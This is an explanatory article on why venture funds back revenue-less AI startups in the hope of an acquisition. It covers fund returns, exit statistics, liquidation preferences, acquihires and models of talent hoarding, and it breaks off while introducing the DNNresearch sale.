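# Funding AI startups for acquisition rather than revenue

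## How venture capital funds earn their return

Venture capital is money that specialised funds invest in young private companies in exchange for shares. Some AI startups raise it with no revenue and no settled plan for earning any, because their investors expect a larger company to buy the firm, its technology or its team. Bun, for example, gave away a tool for running JavaScript programs, raised $26 million from venture investors, and had no revenue when the AI developer Anthropic bought it in December 2025. A company like this can still be a good investment for a venture fund because of how the fund makes its money.

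Most of the money in a venture capital fund comes from outside investors. *No Exit* (Broughman, Wansley and Weinstein, 2025), a law review article on how startups leave private ownership, describes the usual arrangement. Pension funds, university endowments, mutual funds and sovereign wealth funds commit capital as limited partners, who stay out of the fund's decisions. A venture capital firm runs the fund as its general partner, picks the startups and often takes a seat on their boards. The firm collects an annual fee, usually 2% of the committed capital, regardless of how the startups perform. It also keeps 20% of any profits the fund makes. A fund traditionally lasts ten years, and the firm aims to make each company as valuable as it can within five to seven years.

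A startup raises money in stages, selling new shares every twelve to twenty-four months in rounds called seed, Series A, Series B and so on. Investors who dislike its progress can decline to buy more. Each round sets a price for the whole company. Suppose a fund pays $4 million for new shares in a startup that both sides value at $16 million before the investment. The post-money valuation, which includes the new cash, is $20 million, so the fund owns a fifth. A year or two later, other investors put in $12 million at a value of $48 million before their money. They now own a fifth of a $60 million company, and the first fund's stake has shrunk from 20% to 16%, which investors call dilution. Dilution does the fund no harm while the price keeps rising, since its smaller stake is now worth $9.6 million on paper, up from the $4 million it paid. The values before each investment in this example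 are close to the US medians for 2025, which NVCA (2026), the yearbook of the American industry's trade association, puts at $16 million for a seed round and $49 million for a Series A.

Suppose a whole fund has $100 million. Fees of 2% a year use up $20 million over ten years, and the other $80 million buys $4 million stakes in twenty startups. Ten of them fail outright, six return the $4 million, and three return three times that. The fund has then collected $60 million from nineteen companies, $40 million less than its limited partners put in. If the twentieth brings in $160 million, the total is $220 million. The venture firm keeps $24 million of the profit, and the limited partners receive $196 million, nearly double what they put in. Almost three-quarters of the proceeds come from that one company, which has to sell for $1 billion if the fund's stake is 16%.

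The example is invented, but investors do think in these proportions. Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist quoted by NVCA, expects 2 or 3% of startups to account for 85 to 90% of the total value. This is also why a venture fund will back a company that no bank would lend to. A bank gets back only its loan with interest, however large the borrower becomes, so it needs a borrower with income. A fund owns shares, so one enormous success pays for its investments in many companies that never earned anything.

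None of the sums above includes the startup's revenue, because the fund earns its return at the exit, the event that turns an investor's shares in a private company into cash or tradable stock. A young company that earns money normally spends it on growth, and a fund with a ten-year life could not wait for dividends anyway. Revenue still helps by lengthening the runway, which is how long a company can operate on the cash it has, and so delaying the next round of dilution. Most importantly, revenue is evidence of what the company will sell for, because buyers can use paying customers and rising sales to project future income. But a buyer may have other reasons to pay a high price, and in that case the lack of revenue does not reduce the fund's return.

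Investors can sometimes get out earlier by selling their shares privately to other investors. NVCA puts such sales at $106.3 billion in 2025, about as much as IPOs brought in. But twenty well-known startups made up 86.4% of trading on one large marketplace, so the backers of an obscure company with no revenue can hardly count on selling this way.

### Selling the company or listing it

In an acquisition, one company buys the whole of another. An IPO, or initial public offering, is the first sale of a company's shares on a stock exchange. A cash acquisition is simpler for investors because the money arrives when the deal closes and the fund can pass it on. If the buyer pays in its own shares, the benefit to investors depends on how easily they can sell them. After an IPO, the main shareholders usually have to wait six months before selling, and the price can fall a long way in that time.

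Founders have more to lose from a sale. Broughman and colleagues point out that the new owner may fire them, break up the team or use the technology for something they never intended. An IPO leaves them in control and gives the company listed shares it can use to buy other firms. Employees who own shares can profit from either exit, though after an acquisition their jobs depend on the buyer's plans.

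*Venture Capital & the Decline of IPOs* (2026), a working paper, tries to measure how far founders and investors disagree. It covers 592 companies that filed for an IPO between 1996 and 2015 and were eventually acquired, either after listing or instead of listing. Around 16% withdrew their filings, and venture-backed companies did so at nearly the same rate as the rest. But 27.8% of the venture-backed withdrawals (15 of 54) earned a positive risk-adjusted return, compared with 12.5% of the others (5 of 40). The paper's explanation is that founders get a personal benefit from running a listed company, which its model puts at 26.7% of the firm's value. Venture capitalists don't get this benefit, so they accept takeover offers that a founder would refuse. The direction of this effect is plausible, but its size is less certain, because both groups of withdrawals are small and the main estimate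 is statistically significant only at the 10% level.

### The exit record since 1985

Broughman and colleagues charted four decades of US venture-backed exits from the trade association's yearbooks. IPOs often made up more than 80% of exits in the 1980s and early 1990s, but less than 20% in every year from 2001 to 2023. In several years after 2000, however, they accounted for more than 60% of the total dollar value of exits.

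If a startup exits at all, another company will probably buy it, but much of the industry's return in dollars has come from a small number of very large listings, the kind of result that rescued the imaginary fund above. An investor who plans only for a sale is betting on the common exit and giving up much of the chance at the most lucrative one, so the sale has to fetch an unusually high price to make up for that.

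The dollar figures somewhat overstate IPOs relative to acquisitions, because every IPO has a public price, while the yearbooks have prices for fewer than half of acquisitions. The count has a smaller flaw, which is that it treats mergers with SPACs (listed shell companies set up to take private firms public) as acquisitions. Counting those deals as IPOs would raise the IPO share for 2021 to about 20%, which hardly alters the trend.

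Acquisitions also depend less on timing than public listings do. Almost three times as many venture-backed companies went public in 2014 as in 2016, while the number of acquisitions has grown fairly steadily. A fund that reaches its tenth year in a bad market for new listings may still find buyers for its companies.

### Why sales overtook listings

Ederer and Pellegrino (2023), in *The Great Startup Sellout and the Rise of Oligopoly*, link the shift from IPOs to acquisitions with the power of large companies. According to their summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, there were about nine IPOs for every acquisition in the late 1980s and early 1990s. By 2019, there were just over 100 IPOs and more than 900 acquisitions. The number of venture-backed startups rose sharply over the same period, so a shortage of startups cannot explain the shift.

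Ederer and Pellegrino use a model of competition in which a firm needs some minimum productivity to enter a market without losing money, and they estimate how far newly listed companies exceed that minimum. The average margin rose from around 10% in 1997 to over 20% in 2019, which suggests that staying independent has become worthwhile only for stronger firms. They also find that Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon came to face less competition from similar products over two decades of buying startups. They call all this evidence suggestive and rightly leave the question of cause open. Buying startups may have made the giants hard to challenge, or startups may sell because the giants have become hard to challenge for other reasons.

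There are several rival explanations for the decline in IPOs. *Venture Capital & the Decline of IPOs* reports recent evidence that a popular one, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, accounts for roughly 7% of the decline, which began in the mid-1990s. People blame this US law because its audit requirements initially cost a listed company between $1.5 million and $7.3 million to meet, by one estimate that Broughman and colleagues cite. Such costs weigh most on small firms, which also had the steepest fall in IPOs. Changes to market rules in the early 2000s also made small listings less attractive by giving stock analysts less reason to follow small companies.

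Another explanation is economies of scale and scope. A large firm can earn more from a new product than a small one can, so the small firm does better by selling itself to the large one. Private capital has also grown, so companies that once needed the stock market can now raise very large sums without it, and many stay private. This helps explain why there are fewer IPOs but does little to explain why acquisitions rose. For a startup with no revenue, economies of scope are the most encouraging explanation, because they give a buyer a reason to pay for technology that the startup could not have turned into a business itself.

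### Exits in 2025 and 2026

NVCA counted 1,463 US exits in 2025, worth $217.1 billion. That value was more than double the 2024 figure and about 27% of the 2021 record.

| US venture-backed exits, 2025 | IPOs | Acquisitions |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 49 | 1,396 |
| Total known value | $105.2 billion | $109.0 billion |
| Median value | $1.05 billion | $150 million |
| Median time from first venture funding | 7.85 years | 5.08 years |

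IPOs were about 3% of exits and nearly half of the value. The proportions are similar in the yearbook's second breakdown, which counts buyouts separately and lists 66 listings, 1,029 acquisitions and 315 buyouts. The values for acquisitions are uncertain because only 193 of the 1,396 had a published price. NVCA suspects that most of the others were distressed sales or acquihires, which are acquisitions made mainly to employ the startup's staff. The $109.0 billion includes $20 billion for the chip designer Groq, although Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its leaders without buying the company.

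Even a sale at the $150 million median, which leaves out the quiet sales, would have left the imaginary fund with a loss. A 16% stake would bring in $24 million, six times the original investment. If that sale replaced the $1 billion success, the fund would collect $84 million on the $100 million it raised. (This ignores liquidation preferences, contract terms that let investors take a set sum from a sale before ordinary shareholders get anything.) A startup built to be sold therefore has to sell for a lot, or its investors need several such sales in one fund.

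A company like Bun could not go public. Silicon Valley Bank, in an analysis cited by NVCA, looked at roughly 726 unicorns, private companies valued at $1 billion or more. It found that about 37 met the usual standard for an IPO, which is $300 million in revenue and a growth rate and profit margin that add up to at least 40%. Acquirers will buy much younger and smaller companies. Three-quarters of the acquisitions in the first nine months of 2025 were of companies that had not raised funding beyond a Series A, according to PitchBook-NVCA (2025), a quarterly report by NVCA and the data firm PitchBook.

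The totals for 2026 are much larger because of a handful of companies. Exits in the first quarter came to $347.3 billion, but GamesBeat's *Q1 2026 hit big VC records* (2026) reports that the figure falls by 86.6% without the five largest. The sales of the AI company xAI and the security company Wiz made up 81.2% of the quarter's total, according to PitchBook-NVCA (2026). SpaceX, which bought xAI, was still private, so xAI's investors had to wait for SpaceX's IPO in June before they held shares in a listed company. That IPO valued SpaceX at $1.7 trillion, 17 times the next-largest listing of a US venture-backed technology company, according to GamesBeat's *SpaceX drives VC exits and IPO value to all-time record* (2026). Anthropic went public in November, raising $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News (2026), and ended its first day of trading with a value of $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan,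 2026).

Apart from the giant IPOs, little has changed. Only 18 companies went public in the third quarter, while 992 unicorns were still waiting (NVCA, 2026). Emily Zheng, an analyst at PitchBook, told Garfinkle (2026) that without the giant IPOs, the year's exit value is as low as in every other year since the pandemic. AI startups in particular seem to be heading for acquisition. In October, PitchBook (2026) cited reported talks by Nvidia to acquire Reflection and by Amazon to acquire Decart as support for its hypothesis that AI companies exit through acquisitions. But an acquisition can bring far less than an earlier valuation. Investors valued the software company Airtable at $11.7 billion in 2021, and Bending Spoons bought it in 2026 for $1.28 billion.

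## The argument for funding a startup that has no revenue plan

Most startups have no revenue when they first raise venture money. They have an idea, and their investors expect income to follow. What needs explaining is an investor who puts money in without expecting any. The argument for doing so has five premises:

1. Investors make their money at the exit.
2. Some buyer will value the startup above its stand-alone value, which is what it is worth from the profits it could earn as an independent company.
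3. The startup can prove that value before it has sales.
4. The authorities will allow the deal.
5. The price will exceed what investors paid by enough to cover the failures.

The safest of these claims is that investors make their money at the exit, but a sale doesn't always give them cash. Marquette Associates' *The Seller Becomes the Buyer*, a note by an investment consultancy, reports that venture-backed companies made more than 38% of the purchases of US venture-backed startups in 2025, up from roughly 20% a decade earlier. A venture-backed buyer may pay in unlisted shares, as SpaceX did for xAI, and Broughman and colleagues do not count a sale for such shares as a real exit. A startup with no revenue also has to live on investors' money until it finds a buyer, which typically takes about five years.

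The premise about buyers depends on the difference between what a startup is worth on its own and what it is worth to a particular buyer, meaning how much better off that buyer is with the startup than without it. CCIA's *Irreplaceable Acquisitions*, a study by the economist Susan Woodward for an industry group of technology companies, notes that many valuable startups had developed a single asset, such as an authentication or streaming tool, that worked only as part of a larger business. A buyer may also want to keep a startup's staff away from a rival. *Startup Acquisitions* (Benkert, Letina and Liu, 2025) shows in a model that this motive can lead a company to make a purchase that looks unprofitable in isolation. The premise is false if every likely buyer can build the same thing cheaply, hire the staff directly or do without it.

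A startup with no sales needs other evidence of its value that buyers will trust. *International Outcomes of Venture-funded Companies* (Blosser, Delgado and Woodward, 2023), a study funded by Meta, cites figures showing that 53% of the biotech companies that went public between 2001 and 2022 had no revenue. Investors accepted clinical trial results instead. A software startup has no equivalent of a clinical trial, so it has to rely on usage figures or a working demonstration of its technology. The argument for funding it without a revenue plan fails if only paying customers would convince buyers.

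Competition authorities can also stop a sale. In the US, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to notify the agencies of acquisitions above a set size before closing. Broughman and colleagues counted five challenges to startup acquisitions from 2011 to 2019 and fourteen from 2020 to 2023. They had ChatGPT read the US agencies' press releases, and a research assistant checked four of the years. Some startups have recovered after a deal fell through, including Figma and Wiz, but both had real businesses to fall back on. Figma, which makes design software, went public after Adobe dropped its bid. Wiz turned down $23 billion from Google in 2024 and accepted $32 billion eight months later.

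Broughman and colleagues also model what a startup loses when it cannot sell itself. In their model, the sale price and the IPO value are drawn at random from the same range, and the company takes the higher one, or stays private if that is worth more. If both average $100 million and range from $40 million to $160 million, ruling out a sale lowers the startup's expected value by $10 million to $20 million, depending on what staying private is worth. Investors would then want a larger stake for the same money, or would not invest. A startup with no revenue would lose far more, because it has little hope of an IPO, while in the model an IPO is worth as much on average as a sale.

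Even if a startup sells for a high price, the sale may not cover the investor's losses on startups that fail. The investor can calculate how high the price must be to cover them.

### The expected return

An investor's expected proceeds are the probability of each possible outcome times what the investor would receive in it, added up over all the outcomes:

expected proceeds = p₁R₁ + p₂R₂ + … + pₙRₙ

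Here p is the probability of an outcome and R is what the investor receives if it happens. Dividing the result by the sum invested gives the expected multiple, and the investment makes money on average if that multiple is above 1.

Suppose an investor pays $10 million for 25% of a startup that never raises another round. The investor has a liquidation preference equal to the sum invested, so in a sale it can take the first $10 million or 25% of the price, whichever is more. The probabilities below are invented.

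| Outcome | Probability | Investor receives | Founders and staff receive | Probability × investor's receipts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | 60% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Sale at $20 million | 25% | $10 million | $10 million | $2.5 million |
| Sale at $200 million | 13% | $50 million | $150 million | $6.5 million |
| Sale at $2 billion | 2% | $500 million | $1.5 billion | $10 million |

The expected proceeds are $19 million, or 1.9 times the investment, even though the investor loses everything 60% of the time and only gets its money back another 25% of the time. More than half of the expected proceeds come from an outcome with a 2% chance. If the startup closed in that 2% of cases instead, the expected proceeds would be $9 million, which is $1 million less than the investment.

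The $100 million fund in the previous section had only $80 million to invest after fees, so every $10 million invested must bring back $12.5 million just to return the limited partners' money. The investment in the example nearly doubles on average, but only if the chance of the $2 billion sale is really 2%. A 0.7% chance would be enough to return the $12.5 million, and with a 0.2% chance the investor would only get back its $10 million on average. Nobody can reliably tell a 0.2% chance from a 2% chance in a very young company.

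A small fund would also usually miss the big sale. Eight investments of this size would use up the $80 million, and if their outcomes are independent, there is an 85% chance that none of the eight sells for $2 billion. The fund would need 35 investments to have a better than even chance of at least one such sale. The outcomes are hardly independent, though, because AI startups often hope to sell to the same few companies, and if those companies lost interest, all of the investments could fail.

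The result also depends on the other premises. If the authorities blocked half of the $2 billion sales and those startups then closed, the expected proceeds would fall to $14 million. If the $10 million had bought only 10% of the company, the expected proceeds would be $9.1 million, even if every sale went through.

### Dividing the proceeds of a sale

In the $20 million sale, the investor's 25% would be worth only $5 million, so the investor uses its preference and takes $10 million. The founders and staff own 75% of the company but get half of the price. They would get nothing from a sale at $10 million or less. Between $10 million and $40 million, every extra dollar goes to them. Above $40 million, the investor gets more by converting its preferred stock, the shares that carry the preference, into ordinary shares and taking a quarter of the price. The preference matters only in poor sales,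 and in this example it adds just $1.25 million to the investor's expected proceeds.

These are the usual terms. Cooley's *Q3 2026 Venture Financing Report* (2026) covers 162 financings that the law firm handled that quarter. In 97.5% of them the preference equaled the sum invested, and 98.1% used "nonparticipating" stock, which means the investor must choose between its preference and its share of the price.

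WilmerHale's *How liquidation preferences work*, a law firm's guide, explains two versions of the preference that are harsher on founders. If the preference is twice the investment, the investor in the example takes the whole $20 million. With "participating" stock, the investor takes its $10 million plus a quarter of what remains, for a total of $12.5 million, leaving $7.5 million for everyone else. SVB (Silicon Valley Bank) warns that founders frequently accept worse preference terms to get a higher headline valuation, and that this often leaves them worse off at the exit.

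Each later round adds its own liquidation preference. If the company sells for less than the preferred shareholders invested in total, ordinary shareholders get nothing, as explained in *Equity rights and liquidation preferences* by Carta, a company that keeps startups' share records. A startup that has raised $60 million on standard terms must therefore sell for more than $60 million before its founders receive anything. The latest investors may also be repaid first. CCIA describes this arrangement as general, while Carta calls it non-standard.

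### How often startups sell, and for how much

Woodward's study for CCIA covers about 12,000 US venture-funded companies, excluding biotech, that exited between August 2002 and early 2020. About 61% were acquired, 35% shut down and 4% went public. Of the acquired companies, 42% sold for less than they had raised, so their investors lost money. The median company in this group had raised $14 million and sold for $13 million. Founders received nothing from these sales or from the shutdowns, which together made up 61% of the startups.

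CCIA published the study to oppose bills in Congress that would have stopped the largest platforms from buying startups, so it had an interest in showing how much startups need buyers. A more serious problem is that about half of the sale prices are estimates, because buyers tend not to disclose low prices. But using only published prices, as the $150 million median for 2025 in the previous section does, is much more misleading.

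WilmerHale's *2026 Venture Capital Report* (2026) counts 2,825 venture-backed companies that went bankrupt or closed in 2025, and 1,434 that found a buyer or went public. Failures were therefore two-thirds of the total, a little worse than the 60% in the example. Companies that raised only one round, like the startup in the example, have had somewhat better odds of a sale. Blosser and colleagues count 5,546 US companies that first raised money between 1992 and 2017 and exited after one round. About 40% closed and 56% found a buyer. Nearly two-thirds of those buyers disclosed no price, which the researchers treat as a likely sign of a loss.

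None of these figures separates startups with revenue from those without. A startup with no revenue probably does worse than average, since it has no income to keep it running while it looks for a buyer.

The percentages also leave out companies that are still waiting to sell. Walker, in *1.2 Percent of Carta Startups Were Acquired in H1 2025*, found that only about one in eighty startups on Carta sold in the first half of 2025. At that pace, about 11% would sell within five years. Carta's *For startups seeking an exit in 2026, AI-powered growth is the difference* (2026) counts 421 acquisitions in the first half of 2026, the most for any first half on record but only 16% more than a year earlier.

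Blosser and colleagues, who use a later version of Woodward's data, give totals that allow a rough check on whether sales have covered the failures. The technology companies that found buyers had raised $210 billion and sold for $486 billion, while those that closed had raised $82 billion. Leaving out IPOs, the sales brought in 1.66 times the $292 billion that the two groups had raised. Investors had to share that $486 billion with founders and staff, who owned part of the companies. To cover a typical fund's fees, investors needed to get back 1.25 times their money, which was 75% of the sale proceeds. Liquidation preferences may have helped them get near that, but there was little room for profit. Including the companies that went public raises the multiple from 1.66 to about 2.8.

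The sales that do make money are mostly expensive ones. In the top fifth of acquisitions by price, which starts at $46.3 million, only 6% of companies sold for less than they had raised, compared with about half in each of the lower fifths. Listed companies paid an average of $106 million, and other buyers paid $26 million. An investor who needs a big sale depends largely on a few companies. In Woodward's study, 18 of the largest buyers made only 5% of the acquisitions but spent 21% of the money, or roughly $260 million per startup.

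Even the largest technology companies make many small acquisitions. The US Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft to disclose deals from 2010 to 2019 that they had not reported under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act. The FTC's *Non-HSR Reported Acquisitions by Select Technology Platforms, 2010–2019* (2021) lists 616 such deals worth at least $1 million, excluding patent purchases and group hirings. About 65% cost less than $25 million. The study leaves out the deals the companies did report, which were generally larger, so the 65% figure doesn't apply to all their purchases. The 616 also include some minority stakes and purchases of assets.

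At $25 million, the investor in the example would only get its $10 million back. Someone who had paid $1 million for 20% would get $5 million, a good return, but a $100 million fund would need twenty sales like that to return its capital. Founders can receive more from a small sale than their share of the price. In 79% of the deals, the buyer promised founders and key employees deferred or conditional pay, which can come on top of the price.

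### Similar bets

Some investors back a company that gives its product away now but plans to charge for it later. They are betting on its value as an independent business. They would welcome a good acquisition offer, but if none comes, the company can start charging and find out whether anyone will pay. A startup with no revenue plan lacks this fallback. It can be hard for outsiders to tell the two apart, because any founder can add a slide about future subscriptions to a pitch.

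An IPO depends on stock market investors believing that the company will one day support itself, whereas an acquirer only needs a use for what it buys. Walker, in *Most Acquired Startups Raised Less Than 50 Million*, puts the minimum valuation for going public at about $3 billion and thinks $5 billion is more realistic. Companies that list while small also fail more often. In Woodward's data, 40% of those that went public at under $50 million later failed, compared with 7% of all companies that went public.

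Whether acquisitions or IPOs pay investors better depends on the measure. WilmerHale divides the median price by the median sum raised and gets 12.9 for acquisitions in 2025 and 5.4 for IPOs. It concludes that acquisitions have probably earned investors more for thirteen years in a row. Blosser and colleagues use averages from an earlier period and get 2.3 for acquisitions and 6.6 for IPOs. Their figures are the better guide for an investor deciding whether to fund a startup, because they include estimates for acquisitions whose prices were not announced.

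An investor can also hope to resell its shares to the next investor at a higher price. This requires only a more optimistic investor, not a buyer for the whole company. Many private companies now arrange such sales through tender offers, in which the company or outside investors offer to buy shares from existing holders. Carta's *State of Private Markets* counts 396 of these in 2025, up 62% on the year before, with nearly a fifth at companies that had reached Series E or later. But the new holder has paid more for the same shares and still needs an exit. If no acquirer ever comes, whoever owns the shares at the end takes the loss.

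## What the buyer of such a startup is paying for

A startup with no revenue has no profits to sell, so the buyer must be paying for something it can use in its own business. The most the buyer should pay is how much better off it would be with the startup than without it.

Suppose a software company wants to add a feature that would earn it $3 million a month. Its own engineers could build the feature in eighteen months for $15 million. A startup has already built most of it, and if the company bought the startup, it could have the feature running in six months for $5 million on top of the purchase price. Buying brings in twelve extra months of income, worth $36 million, and saves $10 million of engineering. The startup is therefore worth $46 million to this buyer, even if its stand-alone value is only $5 million.

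The startup's owners would gain from any price above $5 million, and the buyer from any price below $46 million. The price within that range depends on who needs the deal more and whether anyone else is bidding. A startup with two months of cash and one interested company may get little more than $5 million.

The $46 million also depends heavily on what the buyer could do without the startup. If the buyer's own engineers needed seven months instead of eighteen, for the same $15 million, the value to the buyer would fall to $13 million, and the founder could lose most of the sale price even though nothing had changed at the startup.

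### Five things a buyer may want

The buyer in this example is paying mostly for time. Other buyers want the technology itself or a team that works well together. Some want to keep the startup away from a rival, and some want to get rid of a product that might compete with theirs. Companies rarely publish their reasons, so outsiders have to infer them from what happens before and after the deal.

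A buyer that wants the technology will normally keep the product running or build it into something else, and it might have settled for a license. Acquiring the patents is a less reliable sign that the buyer wants the technology. *Buying Teams* (Sawicki, 2015) found that in 63 acquihires from 2011 and 2012, the patents nearly always went to the buyer along with the engineers, while the buyer usually discarded the startup's other assets. But a large company may want patents as a defense against lawsuits, and Sawicki suggests that they also hold a team together, because engineers who leave cannot take the patented work with them.

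A buyer that wants the team often closes the product and gives the staff other work. *Acqui-Hires*, a 2012 paper on deals in Northern California, found that 83% of companies making an acquihire stopped operating the startup's product. Google did this in 2010 with reMail, an iPhone app for searching email. Its founder, Gabor Cselle, told Bobkoff (2012) in *The Ethics of "Acqui-hires"* that he went to work on Gmail. After the sale, the reMail code became open source and other developers released their own versions of the app, so Google is very unlikely to have bought it to keep the technology from others.

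Cselle also explained how buying a team saves time. An executive who wants something new built can pull engineers off their current projects, which annoys everyone, or buy a team that has already built something similar. Cselle estimated that an engineer at a big company costs about $250,000 a year, and an acquihired one perhaps $750,000. For a team of four, the difference is $2 million a year, which is less than one month's income from the feature in the example. The best evidence that a buyer wanted to save time would be its schedule, especially if it dropped an internal project after the purchase.

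A buyer's wish to keep the startup from a rival is harder to detect. Signs include a bid soon after a competitor's, a price too high for the buyer's own plans to justify, and a team that has little to do after the acquisition. Internal documents would be better evidence, but usually only regulators and courts see them.

A buyer that wants to remove a future competitor acquires a startup whose product overlaps with its own, then steers the startup's users to its own product. John Coyle, a law professor who studies acquihires, told Bobkoff about Stanza, an e-book reader he had on his iPhone. Amazon bought Stanza and effectively stopped updating it, and a later iPhone update left Coyle unable to open books he had paid for. He believed that Amazon wanted people to use its Kindle app instead. Coyle was guessing at Amazon's motive as a customer, but the overlap between the products makes his guess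 reasonable.

A buyer may close a product because it only wanted the staff or because it wanted the product gone, so a closure alone is weak evidence of why it bought the startup. Buyers can also have several motives at once. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2010 that Facebook bought companies to get excellent people, but Toby Stuart, a business professor at Berkeley, says that purchases made only for talent are small and uncommon. In an interview for Analysis Group's *Does Acquihiring Lead to Better Outcomes in the Technology Sector?*, Stuart describes talent as one main motive among several in many technology deals.

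### Why buy a company to hire its staff

A buyer that only wants the engineers could offer them jobs. California generally does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and investors there seldom sue founders who leave. Buying the company costs more because the buyer must also pay the shareholders. According to Sawicki, the money in an acquihire goes into two pools, one for the engineers the buyer is hiring and one for the startup's shareholders, including its venture investors.

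Coyle and Polsky (2013), in *Acqui-hiring*, interviewed entrepreneurs, investors, buyers and lawyers in Silicon Valley and concluded that reputation is the main reason founders sell their company to a buyer instead of leaving it to take a job there. Founders who leave give their investors nothing and may struggle to raise money again. They also feel some loyalty to those investors, and selling a company to Google sounds better to their friends than abandoning it to work there. Buyers also protect their reputations. According to Fortune (2012), large companies avoid angering venture investors who may later have a better startup to sell.

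These reasons explain why investors get some of the price, but not why they should get much of it. Coyle and Polsky found no settled rule for dividing the price and predicted that investors would come to expect their money back. One of their interviewees guessed that acquihire prices ranged from $200,000 to $50 million, with a median between $3 million and $6 million. Most acquihires happened after a seed round or Series A, when the startup would usually have closed otherwise. Such a sale only limits a venture fund's loss.

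Another explanation is that the buyer wants the whole team. Selby and Mayer (2013) make this argument, and Kim (2020) develops it in *Organizational Mismatch*. People who have worked together for years are more productive together, and they lose some of that advantage if the group breaks up. An outsider also can't easily tell which members of a successful team did the important work. Buying the company avoids that choice, though the buyer also gets any weak members.

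Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke (2024), in *Acquihiring for Monopsony Power*, doubt that wanting to hire a whole team is enough to explain these acquisitions. Companies often hire whole teams without buying their employer, and the paper cites a finding that buyers break up more than 20% of acquihired teams. It proposes that a company buys a startup to remove the other main bidder for the startup's employees.

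Suppose an engineer produces $1 million of value a year at a startup and would produce $1.2 million at a large company. The engineer will work for $400,000 and values the enjoyment of being at the startup at another $300,000. If the large company tries to hire the engineer directly, it can offer up to $1.2 million. The startup can match that by paying $900,000, because the enjoyment makes up the difference, so the engineer stays.

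Now suppose the large company tries to buy the startup instead. If nobody else were bidding for the engineer, the startup's owners would keep $600,000 of the value the engineer produces, so they will sell for that amount. The large company then has no competition for the engineer and can pay a salary of $400,000. In total, it spends $1 million on someone who produces $1.2 million. The buyer gains $200,000, but the engineer loses a job whose enjoyment was worth $300,000 and earns less than half of what the startup would have paid to counter a direct offer.

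The buyer's threat to hire staff directly can also lower the price the owners get for the startup. If the large company can still try to poach the engineer after its offer fails, the startup will have to pay the $900,000 wage and will make only $100,000. A buyer with all the bargaining power could then get the startup for as little as $100,000 instead of $600,000. This is a risk for investors in a startup whose only asset is its staff.

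The model assumes that very few employers can make full use of the engineer's skills, and more bidders would weaken the effect. It fits ordinary employees, who usually have no say in a sale, much better than founders, who negotiate their own terms. Cselle's estimate that an acquihired engineer costs three times as much as a normal one doesn't suggest that buyers underpay founders. For other staff, there is some evidence of harm. Arnold, Milligan and colleagues (2026), in *Job Transitions and Employee Earnings After Acquisitions*, found that employees' earnings fell after Canadian companies were taken over. But the study covers mergers in general, and most of the fall was among people who moved to other employers, so it doesn't show that buyers used their position to hold down pay.

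Buyers sometimes hire the founder without buying the company. The Reynolds Center for Business Journalism describes a startup founder who turned down Meta's offer of $125 million over four years, then left the startup when Meta doubled it. For that much money, a founder may be willing to disappoint some investors.

### Buying a startup so that a rival cannot

When a buyer wants to pre-empt a rival, the startup's value to it depends on how much better off it would be owning the startup than seeing the rival own it. Benkert and colleagues model this for a startup that doesn't compete with either of two large firms, so neither has any reason to buy it just to close it.

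In an example of their model with invented numbers, each large firm earns 100 and the startup earns 5. A firm that is a poor match for the startup's staff would earn 103 after buying it, before subtracting the price. A well-matched firm would earn 115, and its rival's profit would fall to 85. Each firm knows how well it matches the staff but not how well its rival does. The first firm to discover the startup can make an offer, and if it doesn't buy, the other firm gets a chance.

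Suppose the first firm is a poor match. On its own terms the purchase is a bad one, since it would pay 5 to raise its profit by 3. But if it does nothing, a well-matched rival will buy the startup, because 115 is more than the 105 that the rival and the startup earn separately. A poorly matched rival will leave it alone. The first firm's profit in each case is:

| First firm's decision | Rival is well matched | Rival is poorly matched |
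|---|---|---|
| Buys the startup for 5 | 98 | 98 |
| Leaves it alone | 85 | 100 |

Let λ be the chance that the rival is well matched. Leaving the startup alone gives the first firm an expected profit of 85λ + 100(1 − λ), or 100 − 15λ. Buying gives it 98. Buying is therefore better whenever

98 > 100 − 15λ, which means λ > 2/15

A 14% chance that the rival is a good match is enough to make the purchase worthwhile. The buyer and the startup together earn 103 after the purchase, down from 105, and the staff work where they are less productive. Benkert and colleagues call this talent hoarding.

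The most the first firm would pay is 3 + 15λ. If λ is one half, that is 10.5: 3 for the profit the staff add and 7.5 for keeping them from the rival. In the model, the startup still sells for 5, because the first firm has all the bargaining power and makes its offer before anyone else knows the startup exists, so the owners have no better option. An investor who hopes that two large companies will overpay to spite each other needs both to know about the startup.

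Suppose they do, and both bid at once. The poorly matched firm expects its rival to win if it drops out, so it would pay up to 18, the difference between 103 and 85. The well-matched firm's limit depends on what it would earn after losing, which the example hasn't specified. If it would earn 95, it will pay up to 20, so it wins at a price of about 18. The startup gets more than three times as much as before, and the staff go where they are most useful. If it would earn 99 after losing, it will pay only 16, and the poorly matched firm wins. Benkert and colleagues think this result is unlikely when the firms sell similar products.

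The startup's bargaining power has a similar effect. If the owners can claim half of the surplus from a sale to a well-matched firm, the first firm must offer more to stop them from waiting, so hoarding is profitable only if λ exceeds 1/5. If they can claim all of the surplus, λ must exceed 2/5. Greater bargaining power never eliminates hoarding with these numbers, though it can with others.

Hoarding also stops when there are many competitors, because each has less to lose if one of the others improves. But adding a competitor doesn't always reduce hoarding. In one of the paper's examples, three firms hoard more than two do. A dominant firm with a challenger has the strongest motive to hoard, since it has more profit to protect. Instead of buying the whole startup, a large firm may also spend less on a minority stake that lets it block a sale to its rival.

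In this model, a firm that buys technology it can't use well can sell or license it to the rival for more than it is worth to keep, but it can't resell staff. Pre-emptive purchases should therefore matter most when the startup is valuable for its team. The paper has no data on how common such purchases are.

### The auction of DNNresearch

Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, set up DNNresearch in 2012 with two graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. The company consisted of these three people and had no product. But the students had developed a system that greatly improved on earlier methods of recognizing objects in images, according to the University of Toronto's *Google acquires U of T neural networks company*. They trained it on two graphics processors in Krizhevsky's bedroom.

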